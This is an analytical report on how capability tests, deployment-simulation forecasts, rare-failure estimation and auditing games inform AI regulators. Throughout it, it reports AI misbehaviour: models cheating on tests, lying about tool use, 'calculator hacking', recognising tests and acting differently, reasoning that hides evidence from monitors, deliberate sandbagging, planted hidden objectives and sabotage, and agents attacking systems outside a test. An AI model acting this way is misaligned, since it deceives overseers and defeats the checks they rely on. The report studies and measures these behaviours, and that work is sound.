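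As with jailbreaks, the number of attempts matters. Sonnet 4.5 did significantly better on CyberGym when Anthropic allowed it 30 attempts at each task instead of one. The average attempt cost $1.53, so 30 attempts cost about $46 per task, which a state or most criminals could easily afford.

A model may also refuse a task, or deliberately do badly. Anthropic looked for refusals in the May tests and found that they had not lowered the scores. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, but outside evaluators can help. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning during tests. METR concluded that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, but also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model gave METR more confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading.

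Outside testers do not always foresee more than the developer does. The July results in the table come from Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which describes work with the testing company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The company's testers noticed the improvement in multi-step attacks, but also the weakness in long-term planning that might have reassured a regulator. British and American government institutes had also tested Opus 4 before release, but Anthropic arranged no new government tests of Opus 4.1 because it considered the changes incremental.

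Even the total number of tests can be unclear. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives Opus 4's score as 31 out of 48 challenges, but Anthropic's published results for the same five categories add up to 31 out of 58. The scores are 65% and 53%, so a regulator with a 60% threshold would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which total it used.

### From finding flaws to a surge of them

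Recorded software flaws surged in 2026, largely because AI had become good at finding them. The Sonnet 4.5 card contained an early sign of this ability. While working on CyberGym, the model found 197 crashes that might have been security flaws, spent about three hours improving its method for sorting them, and picked out six promising candidates. Anthropic estimated that sorting them by hand would have taken a day and a half to ten days.

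However, the most obvious statistic for tracking the discovery of new flaws was misleading. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, and also records whether it finds a different one. The chance of finding a different flaw fell from one generation of Claude to the next. Anthropic explained that newer models were better at finding the flaw they had been asked to find. A regulator who relied on this number would have concluded, shortly before the surge, that the danger was falling.

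Some tests then became too easy to give any warning. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, lists first-attempt scores on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of them, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved 100%, so Cybench could not measure how much more capable Mythos Preview was. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* used harder tests, including simulated attacks with many steps, and found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier leading models. Anthropic limited the model's release to trusted cyber defenders.

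The tests showed the general direction of dangerous capabilities months in advance, but outsiders could see this only in the detailed results. A regulator would learn most from tests that models still fail and that give the models the tools a capable attacker would use. Once a model scores close to 100% on a test, the developer should replace the test rather than keep reporting the scores.

### Biology has few outcomes to check

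Developers test biological capabilities at least as carefully, but it is much harder to check the results of these tests against real events. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. It judged that Sonnet 4 did not need them. The evidence for Opus 4 included a trial of how much the model helped people, expert red-teaming, and automated tests of virology and of evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

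Anthropic used only automated tests for Opus 4.1. On one set of questions about novel biological engineering, the model scored 0.48, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4, each with a margin of 0.09. These results support Anthropic's claim that little had changed between the two models but can't show how much either would help a real attacker.

A year without an attack would also provide almost no evidence about whether the warning was justified. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. That increase would be alarming, but the chance of a year without an attack would fall only from 99.99% to 99.9%.

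Safeguards make the outcome even harder to interpret, because they may have prevented an attack. They may also not work as described. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse. Trials that compare what people can do with and without a model are probably the best substitute for real outcomes, but Anthropic skipped them for Opus 4.1.

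### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

Developers also treat the ability to speed up AI research as dangerous, because faster progress leaves less time to test each new model. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

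In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

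METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The main problem was that the public version didn't say how close and uncertain the judgement had been.

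METR also published its own estimate in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Basis of METR's estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier rate |
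|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The team was not unanimous, and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration was subjective. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Its findings are still good evidence that the August wording was too confident, but they do not prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

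### What outsiders could have known sooner

Months earlier, in May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Another clue came in July from a figure Anthropic had disclosed. Its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, tried several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That result assumes the code was as good and as concise as before.

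Doubling researchers' output does not double the pace of progress, because they also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which research labour and experimental compute matter equally. In that model, doubling the labour alone speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by only

$$\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4 \text{ times}$$

and overall progress by less, since it also depends on training compute. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would at first take a four- to ninefold increase in effective labour. The code figure was therefore a reason to investigate, but it could not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

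Information about internal-only models was more useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from public models alone could be read as a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Adding recent unreleased models made a lasting acceleration much more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Regulators who require test results only when a model goes on sale would miss this evidence.

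METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. METR could describe which redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement, and Brinsa reports that METR considered this far from ideal.

A report without redactions is not necessarily more informative. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers a different part of the August report. Anthropic redacted nothing from it, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's own internal report. The deeper investigation produced more confidential material to redact. A regulator with the power to receive confidential evidence could avoid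 this trade-off between depth and openness if its staff could interpret the evidence.

Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's assessment. It had said in the securities filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thinks they may have, the public learned of it almost four months late.

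## Forecasts of misbehaviour checked after release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT would misbehave in each of 20 ways with a new model, then measured how often it did after release. Their forecasts could be proved wrong, unlike most test results in a system card. A score of 94% on a set of difficult prompts, for example, doesn't imply any particular rate of misbehaviour in real use. The study is probably the most direct test so far of whether information available before release predicts a chatbot's behaviour afterwards. But OpenAI was studying its own models, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations or repeat the measurements.

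### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick recent conversations with the previous model at random, choose a user message in each one, and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions labels each response. The share of responses that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
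5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

A grader that is too strict inflates both rates, so the comparison can be fair even if neither rate is exactly right. The model writes only one response per conversation, so the simulation can't show how a user would have reacted to it. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

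The researchers express the error of a forecast as a ratio, which they call the symmetric multiplicative error:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}},\ \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

Each forecast is scored by the factor by which it misses the actual rate, so a perfect forecast scores 1. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both score 1.5. Predicting 2 cases instead of 1 counts as much as predicting 200 instead of 100, which suits a study where some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. The researchers add half a case to every count to avoid dividing by zero.

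### What OpenAI tested

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories are kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. One of these is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

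OpenAI left out business customers, conversations with attached files, its programming agent Codex, and all traffic from companies that build on its models. The results therefore describe ordinary use of ChatGPT by people who let OpenAI learn from their conversations, and for GPT-5.4 they cover only two weeks.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. The researchers could not have fitted them to the outcomes, but the forecasts came too late for a regulator to read before the release.

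They compared the simulation with two alternatives. One was the set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved, that OpenAI already used for its system cards. The other was to assume that each behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the last one.

### Which behaviours would become more common

Nine categories of forbidden content appear in both the simulation and the difficult-prompt tests. Over three changes of model, that gives 27 cases in which a rate could rise or fall. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%).

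With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 64% to 100% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for the difficult prompts. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the release with blinded forecasts. Forecasts based on the simulation were right in all four, and those based on the difficult prompts were right in two.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism test, so the test predicted no change each time, but the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. Without those three, seven of the remaining ten predictions would have been correct. Part of the simulation's lead therefore comes from a test that had become too easy, and a developer could fix that by writing a harder one.

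The published rates also make it possible to treat each method as a warning sign. Suppose that a regulator takes any predicted rise as a warning, and wants to catch the eight cases in which the real rate rose by a factor of at least 1.5:

| Source of the warning | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 7 of 8 (88%) | 4 of 19 (21%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
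| Difficult-prompt tests | 5 of 8 (63%) | 9 of 19 (47%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

A large rise occurred in 30% of all cases, and in 36% of those where the score on difficult prompts got worse. This small difference helps to explain why some score gets worse in nearly every system card without much consequence. In GPT-5.1, for example, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent crime more than doubled, while the real rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. Difficult prompts show how a model handles the hardest cases, which may be too rare to affect the overall rate.

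A warning from the simulation was much more informative, though the numbers are small and most of the cases are retrospective. The table also leaves out the dishonest behaviours, where the simulation made its largest mistake.

### The last model's rate is hard to beat

Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not predict rates significantly better than assuming they would stay the same (p = 0.66, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). It was closer to the real rate in 11 categories and further away in nine. Based on the published figures, the median error was about 1.5 for both methods.

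| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(All rates are per 100,000 responses.)

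The simulation did best at forecasting the threefold rise in lying about tools. Nobody could have foreseen that rise from GPT-5.2's record, and the forecast was only 4% too low. The simulation failed on calculator hacking. It predicted that the behaviour would almost disappear, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. A regulator who had relied on the previous model's rate of calculator hacking would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

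Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from the three releases. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any method that gets such differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of just under 0.9 both for the simulation and for using the previous model's rate as the forecast.

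The simulation looks better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate than last model's rate for eight. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the study, emphasises this comparison. The comparison favours the simulation because using last model's rate means assuming no change, which is bound to be wrong for behaviours that changed a lot. A regulator can't know in advance which behaviours those will be. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures but doesn't mention last model's rate.

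The finding of no overall gain is also fragile. The statistical test gives most weight to common behaviours, and the simulation would have come out ahead on average if fabricated facts had been excluded. The researchers had originally entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting it turned the simulation's small average lead into a small deficit. They disclosed the mistake even though the correction made their own method look worse, which is a reason to trust the rest of their account.

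A regulator can reasonably treat the previous model's measured rate as a strong forecast in itself, and expect the simulation to add information mainly when the new model behaves differently from the previous one. However, for a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, possibly because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during that time.

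### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users start having different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the model's real working conditions. The researchers separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour must then come from the simulation, since the model and the conversations are the same.

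The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate responses differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, and report that they have since addressed the difference. If they are right, future forecasts should be considerably more accurate.

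Tool use is harder to test before release. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, many of which change files or contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model make these calls could cause the harm that the test is meant to foresee. Williams and colleagues instead used another AI model to simulate the tools' replies. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier replies, and read-only access to network services. A judge then tried to tell real work from simulated work. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 12% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, which is close to guessing.

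The third step of the method, the search for unknown misbehaviour, has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses, and their audit of real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes the audit would detect anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and one retrospective detection is weak evidence for that assumption.

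Even a good simulation can forecast the rate of a misbehaviour only if there is a grader for it. The 20 categories did not include excessive flattery, the fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of deployment simulation, which may matter more than its accuracy so far, is that GPT-5.2 rarely recognised simulated conversations as tests. The researchers gave the model transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones, many of which involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

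The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for unprompted remarks. The model stated that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of those tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations.

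To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99% of tests. The rate that testers measure is then

$$0.01 \times 2\% = 0.02\%$$

which is a hundred times too low. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have an 82% chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all. The figures are invented and the case is extreme, since many models misbehave in tests that they recognise. The effect can also go the other way, as when a model acts carelessly because it thinks nothing around it is real. Either way, a regulator can't tell from the score alone how much of it reflects the model's awareness of the test.

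Models may increasingly recognise simulated conversations as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. A judge picked the simulated version as the real one 43% of the time, so the imitation was slightly worse than the best in the earlier study.

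In that simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The gap is too large to be chance, and it remained when OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed awareness of a test. But the monitor that assigned the flags relied on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. As evidence against this, OpenAI reports that its other tests, several of which it built after training finished, also found Astra better behaved.

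Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found signs that Astra recognised it was being tested in 41% to 51% of test runs, depending on how long the model could reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. A regulator who saw only those rates could have mistaken them for evidence that the model was safe.

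### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders don't have recent ChatGPT conversations to replay. The best public alternative is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

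Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used public chats to predict how often five OpenAI models misbehaved. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones, and about 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 1 or 100. Such forecasts are accurate enough to separate common behaviours from rare ones, but not to check a developer's precise claim.

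The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or finished work. WildChat contains little agentic work. In the sample, two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. As people give models longer tasks, these conversations will probably become less useful for forecasting misbehaviour.

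Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the dishonest behaviours only slightly, from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose more for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model believed.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response was misaligned, without a fixed list of faults to look for. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were nearly identical. This agreement is puzzling because Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat contains mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up.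 If so, a regulator can learn little from either about rare and serious misconduct. The grader may also favour OpenAI's models, although replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

Nobody has yet compared forecasts based on WildChat with real rates of misbehaviour at a company other than OpenAI. WildChat's conversations came, in effect, from ChatGPT users, so the forecasts may be more accurate for OpenAI's models than for its competitors' models. Only those competitors have the data to check this.

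### Failures too rare to sample

A simulation can reveal only what happens in the conversations it replays. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of a million is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

A tester would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A service with a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. Grading errors make these failures harder to find. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 100,000, a sample of a million responses will produce about ten false flags but have only about a 10% chance of including a real failure. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

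Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to overcome this limit by extrapolation. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that seems harmless may still produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain one with a higher probability than any in a smaller set.

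They measured the probability for each prompt in a small test set and took the ten highest. Then they fitted a straight line to these on a transformed scale and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the probability for the worst prompt one would expect among $n$, the line corresponds to

$$-\log Q(n) = A n^{-k}$$

where $A$ and $k$ are constants that come from the fit. Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. The logarithm has shrunk from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. Another quarter off gives 2.25, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should succeed about once in 180 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 50. A tester could make this forecast without ever having seen a prompt that dangerous. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring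 a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and working out how cold it is further down.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were. Underestimates, which give false reassurance, made up 34% of the method's forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

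A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true rate were 0.1% or 10%, and those rates might call for different decisions. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than harmful help in general, because that takes much less computation. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the method correctly predicted three-quarters of the time whether at least one prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

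The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues never compared a forecast with a real release. They took the small and large sets of prompts from the same source, and the large set was at most 1,000 times the size of the small one. Real attackers change their prompts when they fail, and new users make new kinds of request. The method can therefore suggest how a known risk grows with more use of the same kind, but not what happens when people start using the model differently.

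Another approach is to test the conversations where failures are most likely, then correct the estimated failure rate for that selection. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, but 90% of cases fall within an identifiable 0.1% of conversations. The rate within that slice is about one in 11,000, so a million conversations from it would contain about 90 failures. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that a related technique, importance sampling, beat extrapolation in very small models, and that both beat plain sampling. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* reports that saving for a small open-weight model, Qwen 3 4B. A reader objected that its method could badly underestimate a behaviour that takes several forms, because it might track only one of them.

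All of these methods need some idea of where to look. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of today's conversations, however large, would reveal the fault, and a change of circumstances could suddenly make this extremely rare fault common. Hilton expects more from methods that examine the inside of the model, though experiments so far have used tiny models.

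### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI attached strong warnings to the early forecasts in its system cards. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it estimated that 56 in every 100,000 of the model's responses would break OpenAI's rules on harassment, but it called the method experimental and said the estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

Eleven weeks later, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.6 Sol, about one-sixth of the rate in the earlier card. In the same card, OpenAI also compared the two models directly under the same conditions and found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measures the behaviour. Forecasts from different cards are comparable only if the developer has kept the same method or has rerun the old model.

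OpenAI says the change of method also prevented the fifth step, because it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. It promises to make this check a priority in future. It did test the new simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations, with a median error of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonest behaviour. Those figures measure how well the simulation imitates known conditions, not whether the forecast for the next model was right. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol also contained no calculator hacking, but an earlier version of the simulation had badly underestimated that behaviour, so the real rate is needed before concluding that it has gone.

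One forecast in the GPT-5.6 card has some confirmation. OpenAI used simulated internal coding work to predict that the model would carry out seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission or using credentials the user had not authorised, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of the model's real internal use showed an increase of similar size. The card came out on 9 July, two days before agents that included GPT-5.6 Sol began to break into Hugging Face's systems.

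The forecast was right about the kind of conduct, but it concerned everyday programming, with rates well below 1%. It did not indicate what the model would do in a cyber test with its safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra shows the same gap between everyday programming and cyber tests. Serious flags occurred in 0.06% of its simulated coding tasks. But when the UK AI Security Institute put it in simulated cyber exercises that were very hard to solve and did not mention internet access, it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Both figures can be correct, because a forecast for typical use averages over mostly harmless situations.

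Other companies have started to use simulation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated conversations before customers use them. The simulations revealed faulty tool calls and a wrongly configured system. Nubank uses them to help developers choose between versions, not to test forecasts of how often misbehaviour will occur. OpenAI appears to be the only developer that has published such forecasts and checked them, so the evidence for deployment simulation still rests on one company and one set of blinded predictions.

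## Experiments on what auditors need to see

Researchers can estimate how much a particular piece of information helps by planting a fault in a model, giving auditors different kinds of access to it, and seeing who finds the fault. Records of real failures can't show this, because nobody can rerun a failure with a regulator who has more information. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer in advance, so they can count how often auditors miss the fault and, if they include some models without a fault, how often auditors raise false alarms.

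### One hidden objective, four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which was run at Anthropic. The researchers gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents. They also trained it not to admit to the objective.

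Four teams who knew nothing about the fault tried to find it. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

The result fits the idea that auditors need deep access, but four teams is a tiny sample. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with restricted access. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which mattered more. The data were probably more helpful than usual, because they included documents that described the flaws in plain words. A developer whose model picked up a flaw by accident would have no such documents to search.

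### Automated auditors

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can play it repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes one agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. Another wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had specified, and 88% of the tests measured what they were supposed to. A third investigated the model with the hidden objective, using conversation, data analysis and tools for examining the network's internal activity. It succeeded only 13% of the time, according to a summary of the paper. The human teams had done far better with similar access, so access is of limited use to an auditor without the skill to use it.

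In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many kinds of access on 56 models. They chose 14 faults, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and planted each one in four ways. Half the models learned their fault from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. All had further training, in a milder or stronger form, to stop them confessing. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them described the fault.

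With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts, mostly on faults that show up in ordinary replies. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It let the agent drop the chat format and have the model continue a variety of texts written by a helper model. Two similar tools, which let the agent choose the first words of a reply or have the model write the user's next message, reached 51.6% and 53.2%. Without the helper model, none of the three did better than conversation alone.

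One of the planted faults made the model give Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation, and looking inside the model didn't help. When the agent had two of these models write users' messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts.

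These three tools don't require the model's weights, but they require more access than a public chat window, where users can't remove the chat format. A developer could give a regulator this access without handing over a copy of the model that someone could steal and run elsewhere.

Tools for examining the model's internal activity, which need the weights, had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those. Extra information can also lead an auditor to ask fewer questions of its own. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of earlier conversations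 between the auditing tool Petri and the model, the agent questioned the model about a third as often, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

How a model acquired its fault affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

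### Models that hide what they can do

All 56 of those models had a fault, so the benchmark can't be used to measure a false alarm rate. The UK AI Security Institute included sound models in its auditing game on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on capability tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound, but the team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

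In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to question the five models and examine their internal activity. Two of the models were underperforming. The auditors identified one of these but missed the other, and they wrongly accused all three sound models. Only one of their four accusations was right (25%), which is worse than picking models at random (40%).

In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models further. They found the underperforming model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the sound models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two kinds apart. A regulator who mainly wants to know what a model can do may not need to tell them apart, because the score after this extra training is a better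 estimate of the danger, whatever the reason for the earlier score.

Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide its misbehaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent examined three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not trained to conceal it, and two harmless models. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. With only three saboteurs, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 29% to 100%.

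| Experiment | What the auditors could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Conversation, weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams found the fault |
| Marks and colleagues | Conversation only | 0 of 1 team found it |
| Anthropic's investigating agent | Conversation, training data and internal activity | 13% of attempts |
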